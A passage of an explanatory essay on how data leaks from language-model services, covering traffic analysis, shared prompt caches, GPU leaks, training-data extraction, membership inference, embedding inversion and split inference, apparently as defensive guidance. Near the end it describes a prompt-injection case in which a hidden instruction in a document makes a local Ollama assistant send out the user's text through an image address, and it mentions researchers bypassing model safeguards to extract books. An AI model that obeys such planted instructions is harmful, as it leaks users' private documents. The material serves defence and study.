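| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data in each message |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Decoy messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

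The defence worked poorly in these cases, but sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested.

Microsoft considers its padded service no longer at practical risk, although the detector still scored 92.9% against it. This is more plausible given how rare the target chats would be in real traffic. In the main experiment, the detector scored 93.4% against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service without padding, but its projected precision was only 2.3% when it had to find a tenth of the target chats. That is too low for searching millions of conversations. However, someone watching a single suspect might still learn something, and Microsoft was judging its own product.

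Padding also protects only the applications that use it. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of building an application on a language model and found full defences in only one. Large vendors can change how their own chat pages stream text, but most companies that build on their models cannot easily do so.

The *NetEcho* attacker has access to the same application as the victim, as a curious colleague at the hospital would. The attacker asks many questions, records the encrypted traffic for each, and stores the pairs in a database. Given a victim's traffic, the software finds the most similar recordings and uses a language model to write an answer that fits the subject of those recordings and the lengths observed in the victim's traffic. Another model then predicts the question, and the software repeats the process to refine the question and answer.

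Zhang and colleagues recovered, on average, about 70% of the information in a conversation with medical and legal applications. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so the 70% is not a share of the words, and a successful reconstruction could name the right disease and the wrong drug. Such a reconstruction may still harm a patient who wants to keep a diagnosis private.

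Encrypted traffic could reveal what kind of task a model is doing even if message sizes were hidden. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of agents doing ten kinds of task, from fixing software to analysing contracts. They identified the kind of task with 85 to 86% accuracy using all the traffic data, and with 54 to 59% accuracy from timing after discarding message sizes and volumes. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. For single prompts to a known model, they picked the right one of six categories 67% of the time from the answer's traffic. They were right 52% of the time using only the size of the request, since people tend to send much longer texts to be summarised than to be explained.

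These experiments favoured the attacker. The researchers ran small models on their own server, and the classifier only had to choose among a few categories, one of which always applied. When they trained it on teams organised in one way and tested it on teams organised in another, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

The strongest protection is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate, but this wastes bandwidth and slows every answer. For a hospital that summarises letters, turning streaming off seems better. The clerk would wait a few seconds for the whole summary, and an eavesdropper would see only its total length and how long it took. Microsoft also recommends turning streaming off, along with using virtual private networks and avoiding sensitive subjects on untrusted networks.

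### What a fast answer reveals

Another customer of the provider may share the hospital's cache, even though they cannot see its packets. The server produces the first token of an answer sooner when it can reuse cached computation for the start of the prompt. If all customers share one cache, a customer who gets an unusually fast first token can infer that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

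Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caches shared between accounts in September and October 2024. They sent a string of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a string with the same first 95% from another account and timed the reply. Because the letters were random, nobody else could plausibly have sent the same text. They compared these times with those for completely new strings, and reported caching only if chance would produce so large a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

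Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared the cache among all customers. At OpenAI, this affected an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within one customer organisation, as their documentation stated. After the team reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI closed the leak in its embedding model before the paper came out.

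An attacker has to know the opening text already, which limits what this channel can reveal. Someone with a leaked draft of a merger contract could check whether another customer had recently submitted it, but would not learn which customer. To read an unknown letter, the attacker would have to guess it one token at a time and detect the slightly faster reply when one more token matched, which Gu and colleagues could not do reliably. Each guess also enters the cache, so if the attacker repeats a guess, a fast reply might only reflect their own earlier request.

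### Routers that merge their customers' caches

Providers can separate the caches only of customers they can identify. A router usually sends all its users' requests under its own credentials, so the provider treats thousands of unrelated people as one organisation, and they may share a cache.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. One account could not detect another's prompts when Fahey called the providers directly, but it could at all three through OpenRouter. Groq's replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, so Fahey did not need to time anything. Every test between accounts through OpenRouter produced a match at Groq, compared with only 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when each customer gave OpenRouter their own provider key. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which asked to see the code but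 did not respond after Fahey sent an invitation.

The problem remained in the summer of 2026. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) selected 28 closed models from OpenRouter's list of the most used and tested 24 of them. They found sharing between accounts on at least one route for 12 models. Another 11 gave inconclusive results, and one showed no sharing on the route they tried. None of the five open-source router programs they examined gave each customer a separate provider credential by default.

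Sun and colleagues came closer than Gu and colleagues to reading unknown text. On one commercial route, they recovered a planted eight-word secret in 258 requests. They knew the four possible choices for each word, so there were 65,536 possible combinations. They found no commercial service where they could extract arbitrary text. No one has shown that this method can recover a patient's letter, but it might recover a short code in a known format.

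Gu and colleagues recommended a separate cache for each user and expected this to keep many of the savings from caching, because different users' prompts seldom begin with the same long text. That is less true of coding agents, which put the same public instructions before every user's request. Sun and colleagues examined 17 sets of these instructions, from agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens. When they modelled the cost of 5,713 requests that began with such instructions, fully separate caches cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as shared ones. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them added just 1.7 to 2.5% to the cost, and no customer's private text was available to another.

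This defence is a small burden for what it protects, but a router cannot guarantee it alone. Anthropic allows at most 100 separate workspaces per organisation, and OpenAI separates caches by organisation and does not let customers create additional organisations themselves. A router with thousands of customers will therefore have to make some of them share a cache until providers let it separate caches by customer. In the meantime, a hospital that uses a router can supply its own provider key.

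### Leaks inside a shared processor

A program running on the same graphics processor (GPU) as the model can get closer to the data than any network observer. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs did not clear a small, fast area called local memory when one program finished and another began. An attacker could therefore read the data itself, rather than infer it through a side channel.

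The attack described in *LeftoverLocals* (2024) needed only a short program that repeatedly read a GPU's local memory before writing anything to it. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT running a model with 7 billion weights, each GPU call leaked about 5.5 megabytes. This added up to about 181 megabytes per question, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. According to the paper, researchers had earlier found similar leaks in NVIDIA processors, so the industry had some warning.

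AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* rates the flaw as medium severity and describes a new operating mode that clears the processor's registers between programs and stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time. This mode limits how fully a shared GPU can be used.

*SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that never reads the victim's data, so clearing memory does not stop it. The attack exploits sparse attention, which saves computation on long texts by having the model look up only the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. The choice of tokens depends on the question. In one example, a question about asthma made the model look up different parts of the same medical instructions than a question about obesity did.

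The attacking program cannot see these look-ups, but it shares the GPU's caches with the model and can detect which regions of memory the model has used. Each region holds the data of several tokens, so detecting a region does not identify a single token. The attackers first record many of these patterns for known text and train another model to recognise them. In tests on three language models, they inferred private attributes of the question, such as the type of illness, in 90.9% of cases on average, and reconstructed answers with an average success rate of 87.3%.

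The attack works only if the attacker can run a program on the same GPU with no partition separating it from the service, the service uses sparse attention, and its standard instructions are public and unchanging. Adding randomness to the look-ups weakened the attack but made the model's answers worse. A hospital can avoid the problem by renting a whole GPU, which costs more than a share of one but requires no change to the model.

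Ordinary processors have similar weaknesses. Chen and colleagues list two earlier attacks that monitor the cache while a model looks up the numbers that represent each token. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs a local model's output from traces in a cache.

### Use outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all the attacks reported in these studies. Some of the weaknesses were present in commercial services. McDonald and Bar Or recorded traffic from real providers, and the cache audits ran on live systems. But the researchers sent all the prompts themselves, from their own accounts.

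The lack of known victims of network attacks is weak evidence of safety, because an eavesdropper who only records packets leaves nothing for the hospital or the provider to find. Cache attacks are easier to notice because they require many nearly identical prompts, which a provider could search for if it kept records of prompts.

Most thieves also have better ways to steal data. The intruders whom Dragos caught at hosting companies copied entire prompts, including passwords, without guessing anything from packet sizes. Traffic analysis is most useful to someone who can watch a network but cannot get into the provider's servers, and who needs only the topic of a conversation to act. Microsoft gives the example of an oppressive government looking for people who ask about protests, banned material, elections or journalism.

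## Data that can be recovered from model weights and embeddings

The attacks described so far steal a letter while a model is processing it, or from a stored copy. Once the clerk's session ends, the context window is gone, and the letter can leak only from records that remain, such as a chat history or a log. Anything a model memorised in training, however, lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model, even after the hospital deletes the original letter.

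A provider's promise not to train on customers' data covers only the provider's own models. A hospital may still train a model on its own records and store embeddings of them in a search index.

### Extractable memorisation

Training raises the probability that a model gives to the token that comes next in the training text. If that probability becomes high enough for every token in a passage, the model can recite the passage. Researchers call a passage extractable if the model produces it when given the *k* tokens that preceded it in training. In the usual test, *k* is 50 and the model has to produce the next 50 tokens exactly (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*). For the cardiologist's letter, an attacker would type about 40 words and receive the next 40.

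Carlini and colleagues first extracted training data from a large language model, GPT-2, in 2021. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they recovered hundreds of passages word for word, some rare and sensitive, without access to the model's internals. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce training data despite its safeguards. Langiu (2026) writes in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* that they showed an attacker could extract gigabytes of this data, including personal information.

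Safeguards have improved since then, but they still fail. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models. In the most successful runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

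A famous novel is easy to extract because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet, and memorisation increases with repetition and model size. A patient's letter that appears once in the training data is much safer. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These are averages for particular models and methods, so they don't measure the risk to an individual letter.

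### Memory or a good guess

A model can continue a passage correctly without having memorised it, because some text is predictable. Many models would complete "Please contact us if you have any" with "questions". Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compare text from a model's training data with similar text that it cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the openings of Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. It produced the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictable text. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is rarer but much better evidence of memorisation.

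A model can memorise text that is impractical to extract. If a model produces a passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a *p* of one in 10,000, an attacker needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, counting a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in a newer book by the same author. Some of these probabilities were so small that extraction would take longer than the age of the universe. The relevant figure for theft is the 12.3% of the book that was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

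### Models trained on patients' records

Hospitals have good reasons to adapt a model to their own records, a process called fine-tuning. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Its first diagnosis was then right in 54.8% of cases, up from 48.6%.

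The model also memorized parts of the records. When the researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of a record, 2.29% of its responses contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from that record, compared with none before fine-tuning. With 500 tokens in the prompt, the share was 28.17% after fine-tuning and 7.24% before. Even a model that was not trained on a record can therefore sometimes match 30 tokens of it when the prompt is long enough, perhaps because medical notes are repetitive. Across 10,000 responses, Li and colleagues confirmed 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

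An attacker who copied this method would need the beginning of the patient's record. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested attackers who know much less. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices in the United States, then asked it to write notes about particular patients. In the most revealing experiment, the prompt contained only the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice. An attacker might learn most of these details from an appointment reminder.

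With those details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained a run of at least 30 tokens copied from the patient's records, and these notes drew on 2.81 different records on average. About 36% of the copied tokens were standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. The rest could reveal information, and most of the text copied from medical history sections was specific to the patient.

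Ronaghi and colleagues also used the area under the curve (AUC) to test whether the notes revealed sensitive diagnoses. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen patient with a condition above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. Among notes that mentioned the condition, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For similar patients whose records were not in the training data, the AUC was 0.29 lower for abortion and 0.32 lower for HIV, which is strong evidence that the model used the records and not just the prompt.

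When a generated note indicated that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time. But the researchers had chosen the test patients so that about half had had an abortion, compared with 7.7% of patients in the full training set. With the same error rates, about 80% of such notes would be right across the full set, which is still accurate enough to do serious harm.

The experiment was close to a worst case. Every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, the notes still contained names, and the model was trained on them in three passes, with no later training to refuse such requests. Ronaghi and colleagues present their results as proof that this kind of leak can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. Even so, I think a hospital should give a model trained on identifiable records the same protection as the records.

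### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It can expose private information even if the attacker recovers no text from the record. If a clinic trained a model only on the records of patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

To infer whether a record was in the training data, an attacker typically looks for signs that the model gives it a higher probability than it would have without training on it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the original model it came from, using only the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. Even at these tokens, fine-tuning tends to raise the probability of the correct token if the text was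 in the training data. The score is the sum of the increases in probability divided by the sum of the decreases. The attacker needs the candidate text and access to both models' token probabilities.

Researchers judge these attacks by how many members they find at a very low false-alarm rate because, as with searches for rare chat topics, false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the clinic's training data, and the attack works as well as Ilić and colleagues' did on a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text:

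| False-alarm rate | Members found | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66 | 99 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 14 | 10 | about 58% |

At the 0.1% rate, the best earlier attack found only 1.8% of members, compared with 14.0% for the new one.

Membership inference is much weaker against models that have had only their initial training, known as pretraining. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to learn how a model behaves when a given text is or isn't in its training data. Against models of up to a billion weights trained in the normal way, the attack's AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest it was 0.553. Attacks that needed less computation often did no better than guessing. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text and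 typically shows the model each piece once. When Hayes and colleagues halved the data for one small model and used it twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining and often repeats it. Ilić and colleagues correctly identified 82.6% of the news articles used to fine-tune GPT-2 and 99.0% of those used for Llama 2 7B, at a 1% false-alarm rate. When they instead used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, the share fell to 1.5% for GPT-2, close to the false-alarm rate, but was still 17.6% for Llama 2 7B.

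Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted from a model and how easily it could be identified as part of the training data. A low score on a test for one risk therefore does not guarantee a low score on a test for the other, so a hospital that audits its model should test for both.

### Reconstructing text from embeddings

A search index can leak documents even if nobody trains a model on them. An index for searching by meaning stores an embedding of each passage, which is a list of numbers representing the passage's meaning. If the index also contains the passages, a thief can read them. Some organisations store only the embeddings, or send only those to an outside database company, because they assume nobody can turn them back into text.

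Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is wrong. Given a stolen embedding *e* and access to the embedding model φ, an attacker looks for the text whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Nobody could try every possible text, so Morris and colleagues trained one language model to make a first guess at the text from its embedding. They computed the embedding of that guess, and a second model used the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess. They repeated the correction up to 50 times, keeping several candidate texts at each step.

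The results depend heavily on the text's length and the attacker's effort. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer commercial embedding models, but with at most five corrections and a single candidate.

| Study | Embedding model | Text | Length | Reconstructed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92% |
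| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Clinical notes | 32 tokens | 26% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web pages | About 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web pages | About 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related prompts | 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral's mistral-embed | Health-related prompts | 60–80 characters | 31.6% |
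| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | Health-related prompts | 60–80 characters | 14.8% |

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the first experiment in the table and reached 94%. The health-related prompts were short requests rather than medical records, and many may have begun with stock phrases. For general instructions of the same length, the rate for OpenAI's newer model was 24.5%.

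Exact matches understate the danger because a thief rarely needs every word. Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of the patients' full names from embeddings of the clinical notes, though earlier researchers had invented those names to replace the real ones. One imperfect reconstruction changed the surname Arntson to Arpson but kept the fact that an infant was still on a breathing tube. Longer passages are harder to reconstruct, so if a hospital indexed its letters in passages of several hundred tokens, a thief would probably recover the subject and many of the words, but not an exact copy.

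*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) notes that the reconstruction methods it reviews need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. This requirement is easy to meet when anyone can buy access to the model. An attacker without access may be able to translate the stolen embeddings into those of a different model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) reports that, after such translation, existing tools extracted some information, including names, dates and lunch orders, from as many as 80% of e-mails for certain pairs of models.

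One defence is to add random noise to each embedding. In Morris and colleagues' test, a small amount cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value and made search only about 2% worse. But they did not adapt their attack to the noise, as a real attacker could. Another proposal is to multiply every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) dismisses this because an attacker can undo it by rescaling every embedding to the same length. The safest course is to protect an index as carefully as the documents it came from. Similar questions arise when a phone runs part of a model and sends intermediate numbers to a server.

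### What differential privacy guarantees

Most of these defences work against known attacks. Differential privacy instead limits what any attacker could learn about one record from the trained model. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves chance, *D* a set of records, and *D′* the same set with one record added or removed. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

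Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, including a record in the training data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 2,981 for ε = 8.

Suppose a model trained without the patient's letter would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of stating that she takes antidepressants. Leaving δ aside, training on the letter could raise this chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000 with ε = 1, but to almost 30% with ε = 8. These are upper limits, and the real increase may be far smaller, but ε = 8 gives a hospital only a weak guarantee.

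The formula also bounds how well membership inference can work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, no attack on a model trained with ε = 1 can identify more than about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the same calculation gives 298%, so it sets no limit.

In differential privacy, a "record" might be one note or everything about one patient. The patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' data had 14 notes each on average. If training protects each note with ε = 1, the guarantee for a patient with 14 notes has ε = 14, which allows that patient's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 1.2 million. Anyone who advertises a value of ε should therefore say what counts as a record.

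*LLM-CEG* (2026) describes DP-SGD as the standard algorithm for differentially private training. Ordinary training repeatedly calculates how each example would change the weights and applies the combined change. DP-SGD caps each example's influence, adds random noise to the combined change, and keeps a running total of the privacy lost at each step.

The noise makes the model worse. *VaultGemma* (2025) introduced a Google model with a billion weights, then the largest openly available language model trained privately from the start, and reported that it was less useful than ordinary models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma's answers on science topics had an average factuality score of 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for the much older GPT-2. Private training may not explain the whole gap with Gemma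 3, because VaultGemma's developers used the training data of the earlier Gemma 2.

Private search involves a similar trade-off. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the scores a system uses to choose which passages to retrieve. In one set-up, the accuracy of the answers fell from 55.5% to 39.4% with ε = 1 and to 52.3% with ε = 100. But the formal privacy guarantee is worthless at ε = 100, because its bound is a factor of e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43.

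### Removing duplicates, names or whole records

Models are more likely to memorise repeated passages, so developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training. This is especially relevant to medical records, because doctors often copy text from one note into the next. In Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment, 37.5% of the passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Deduplication takes less computation than differential privacy, but it can miss reworded copies, and a model can still memorise a passage that appears only once. Deduplication may also remove the evidence that a condition persisted from one visit to the next.

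Redaction removes names, dates and other identifying details. Li and colleagues reviewed 200 of their model's outputs by hand and found 30 identifying details that an automatic tool had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive items, such as diagnoses, family relationships and treatments, which standard redaction rules do not cover. A patient's job, town and family history can identify her even without her name. Removing all these details would protect her better but make the records much less useful for training.

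Only leaving a record out of training ensures that the weights hold nothing from it. In Li and colleagues' study, leaving the records out would have meant giving up the improvement in diagnosis, which was 11 percentage points in cardiology. Stopping training when accuracy peaks limits copying without sacrificing accuracy. Another of their models peaked after seven passes through the data, and three more passes made its diagnoses worse and raised the share of responses with copied text from 7.53% to 11.61%. Instead of training on its records, a hospital can also have software retrieve the relevant ones for each request. Privacy then depends on the search index and on who may use it.

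### Guessing personal traits

A model can reveal private details about a person even if it was not trained on that person's data. For example, if someone asks for help with a message that mentions a twenty-year school reunion and a delayed tram on a particular line, the model could use general knowledge to work out the writer's approximate age and city. Langiu cites work by Staab and colleagues showing that language models can infer sensitive personal details with high precision from text that seems harmless.

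Inferring a patient's diagnosis from other details in the prompt differs from both memorisation and membership inference, as Ronaghi and colleagues' comparison helps to show. When the prompt gave only facts such as age, sex and occupation, the model identified the diagnoses of patients in its training data no better than those of similar patients outside it. Its guesses with these prompts were also poor, with an average AUC of 0.528 for patients in the training data. More telling details in the prompt would improve the guesses.

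Differential privacy does not prevent such guesses and isn't meant to. A model trained with a very small ε can still learn that doctors prescribe a certain drug mainly for HIV, because that is true whether or not any one patient's record is in the training data. Removing names from a prompt does not prevent them either. If the clerk deleted the patient's diagnosis of depression from the letter but left the antidepressants in, the model could easily infer the diagnosis.

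## Does running the model on the device keep data safe?

A clerk who removes the diagnosis from the cardiologist's letter still sends the rest of it to a provider. She could avoid sending anything by running the model on her own laptop. The usual argument for this is that the prompt never leaves the device, so no outsider can get the data.

Running the model on the device removes many of the risks of the cloud. If the whole model runs on the laptop and the software around it makes no outside connections, no provider logs the letter, and no court can order a provider to hand it over. No router or reseller handles the request. Someone watching the hospital's network has no streamed packets from which to infer the topic, and no other customer shares the model's cache. The intruders Dragos caught at three hosting companies could not have stolen the letter. PromptArmor, which looks for flaws in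 AI products and sells monitoring for them, grants in its post *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* that an outside company's retention terms and break-ins no longer matter. Running the model in-house can also satisfy rules about where an organisation may process data.

Running the model on the device does not always keep data safe. The software may still send some of its work elsewhere, and an attacker can often reach data that stays on the device.

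### Requests that go to the cloud anyway

Many devices now come with a small language model. cside's *On-Device Inference Is Coming for Your Security Stack* (2026) cites a report by security researcher Alexander Hanff that Google's Chrome was downloading Gemini Nano, a model of roughly 4 gigabytes, without clearly asking for consent. Windows laptops sold as Copilot+ PCs have a neural processing unit, a chip for running such models. On Android phones, Gemini Nano runs inside a system service called AICore, which Google designed without direct internet access. This stops the service from sending data out by itself, but the app that gave it the data usually has internet access and its own copy.

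A device can have a local model that some of its features don't use. Small models do worse on difficult work, so many products handle easy requests on the device and send harder ones to a server. Apple's devices do this, and Apple's servers have special hardware protection. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* describes Context Vault, a feature that Microsoft was testing in October 2026. Users choose what to save on their computers, but cloud models can work on what they save.

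The privacy of a hybrid system depends on the rule that decides where each request goes. Suppose the hospital's assistant summarises 90 of every 100 letters on the laptop and sends the ten longest to a provider. Patients with long medical histories tend to have the longest letters, so the provider would receive some of the most sensitive ones. The provider's terms would apply to those ten letters even though the laptop has its own model, and the clerk might never know which letters were sent.

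A better rule is to divide the work by how sensitive the data is. CaMeL can do this by keeping the letter on the hospital's own machine and sending only the clerk's request to the cloud.

Data can also leave the device in crash reports, diagnostic logs and usage statistics. The company cside, which sells tools for monitoring browsers, points out that these may contain file names or pieces of text even if the software never sends a prompt. It gives no measurements of how often this happens. A hospital can check by recording the laptop's outgoing connections while the clerk uses the model.

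### One model split between a phone and a server

Some developers propose split inference, which divides a large model between the phone and a server. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, each of which transforms lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The phone runs the first few blocks and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to a server that runs the rest. The phone has little to compute, and the developer keeps most of the weights secret. Keeping the user's text on the phone does not by itself make the data private, because the server still receives activations computed from that text.

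Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested whether the server's operator could work out the text from the activations. Their attacker runs the service honestly but is curious, and knows all the model's weights, including those on the phone. The attack has four steps:

1. Pick a random token for each position in the prompt and look up its embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents it.
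2. Run these embeddings through the phone's blocks and compare the result with the activations the phone sent.
3. Adjust the embeddings slightly to make the two more alike, and repeat up to 2,000 times.
4. Replace each adjusted embedding with the nearest one that belongs to a real token.

In symbols, the attacker looks for

ê = argminₑ dist(F(e), h)

where *F* is the part of the model on the phone, *h* is what the phone sent, and *e* is the attacker's guess at the embeddings. Trying every possible text would take far too long. Because embeddings are continuous numbers, the attacker can instead improve a wrong guess a little at a time.

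Fan and colleagues attacked six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion weights, and four Falcon3 models, with 1 to 10 billion. The simulated phone ran each model's first five blocks. They tested general questions and questions that patients had asked doctors on the medical site iCliniq. The patients' questions averaged 112 tokens. With every Qwen3 model, the attack recovered more than 98% of the original tokens, so it got at most about two tokens wrong in a patient's question of average length. The lowest recovery rate was 92.1%, for the smallest Falcon3 model. Reconstructing a general question sent to the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model took about seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

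Recovering a prompt from the activations a phone sends is much easier than recovering text from a search index, because an index stores one list of numbers for a whole passage, whereas the phone sends a separate list for every token. Fan and colleagues also cite a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost always produce different activations, so the activations still contain the information needed to identify the prompt.

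Running more of the model on the phone protects the data only somewhat. In one test with the smallest Qwen3 model, the phone set half of its activations to zero before sending them. The attack recovered 99.6% of the tokens in medical questions when the phone ran two blocks and 75.8% when it ran seven.

The researchers also tried to find out which layers leak most by estimating how far a small error in a layer's output would throw off a reconstruction of its input. In all four models they examined, the activation functions, which are simple non-linear steps inside each block, gave little resistance to reconstruction. These functions can't be removed, because without them the model produced strings of meaningless characters. The resistance of other layers varied widely. The normalisation step in the first block scored 7.5 in one model and 0.33 in another.

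This explanation is less well supported than the finding that the attack works. Fan and colleagues predicted that skipping a resistant layer would make reconstruction easier, but the correlations they report have the opposite sign.

### The price of disguising the activations

One defence is to add random noise to the activations. With the smallest Qwen3 model and general questions, the attacker still recovered 87% of the tokens at one noise level. Ten times as much noise reduced this to 3%, but it also lowered GPT-4o's rating of the model's answers from 2.6 to 0.5 on a four-point scale.

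Fan and colleagues' own defence, PriPert, sets some of the activations to zero, choosing them to mislead a reconstruction as much as possible. These are the results for medical questions with the largest Qwen3:

| Share of activations set to zero | Reconstructed tokens that were correct | Answer quality, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.4% | 3.26 |
| 30% | 75.0% | 2.77 |
| 50% | 54.2% | 2.58 |
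| 70% | 30.6% | 2.28 |
| 90% | 21.8% | 1.99 |

The researchers recommend settings around 50%. That looks like a poor choice for a hospital, because the answers are about a fifth worse than at the weakest setting and more than half of the reconstructed tokens are still correct. Fan and colleagues also found medical text harder to protect than general text, probably because specialised terms have distinctive embeddings. An attacker may therefore be able to recover the name of a drug but not the words around it.

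PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.0 second for simpler ways of setting activations to zero. PriPert would take about nine seconds to process the cardiologist's letter on a powerful desktop graphics card, which is faster than a phone. Protecting only the most revealing words cut the time to about 1.2 seconds per 1,000 tokens, but this requires identifying those words correctly.

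Until a better defence exists, a hospital should treat a split model as if it sends the whole prompt to the provider, and ask the same questions about logs and retention as it would for a cloud model.

### When displaying an answer sends data out

Even if every block runs on the laptop, the model may follow a hidden instruction in an incoming letter that the clerk asks it to summarise, just as a cloud model may.

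PromptArmor found that such an instruction could steal data through Ollama, a widely used program for running models locally. Ollama's chat window displayed any HTML (the language of web pages) that the model wrote, so an attacker's instruction could steal text from the user's uploaded documents through an image address, as in EchoLeak. PromptArmor's summary of the flaw, dated June 2026, also lists a fake overlay that could collect passwords and a weakness in the tool that Ollama used to fetch web pages.

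The fix was to change the chat window. A developer can strip HTML from the model's answers, show them as plain text, or use a content security policy, which limits the addresses a page may contact. None of these depends on where the model runs.

PromptArmor has classified 20 flaws it found in products from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Slack. Nine resulted at least partly from how the software displayed the model's output, and ten at least partly from the step that should have asked the user for approval. One IBM product had both problems. PromptArmor says that none of the 20 resulted from where the model ran. The Ollama case shows that local assistants can leak data, but PromptArmor's list can't be used to estimate how often they do, because the company chose the cases from hundreds of its own findings and most concern cloud products.

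The hospital can block a local assistant from making any outgoing connection, whereas a cloud assistant needs a connection to its provider. A hidden instruction could still distort the summary, but the chat program could not send the letter to the attacker. The clerk would lose web searches and any tool that contacts another system, but she would hardly need these to summarise letters.

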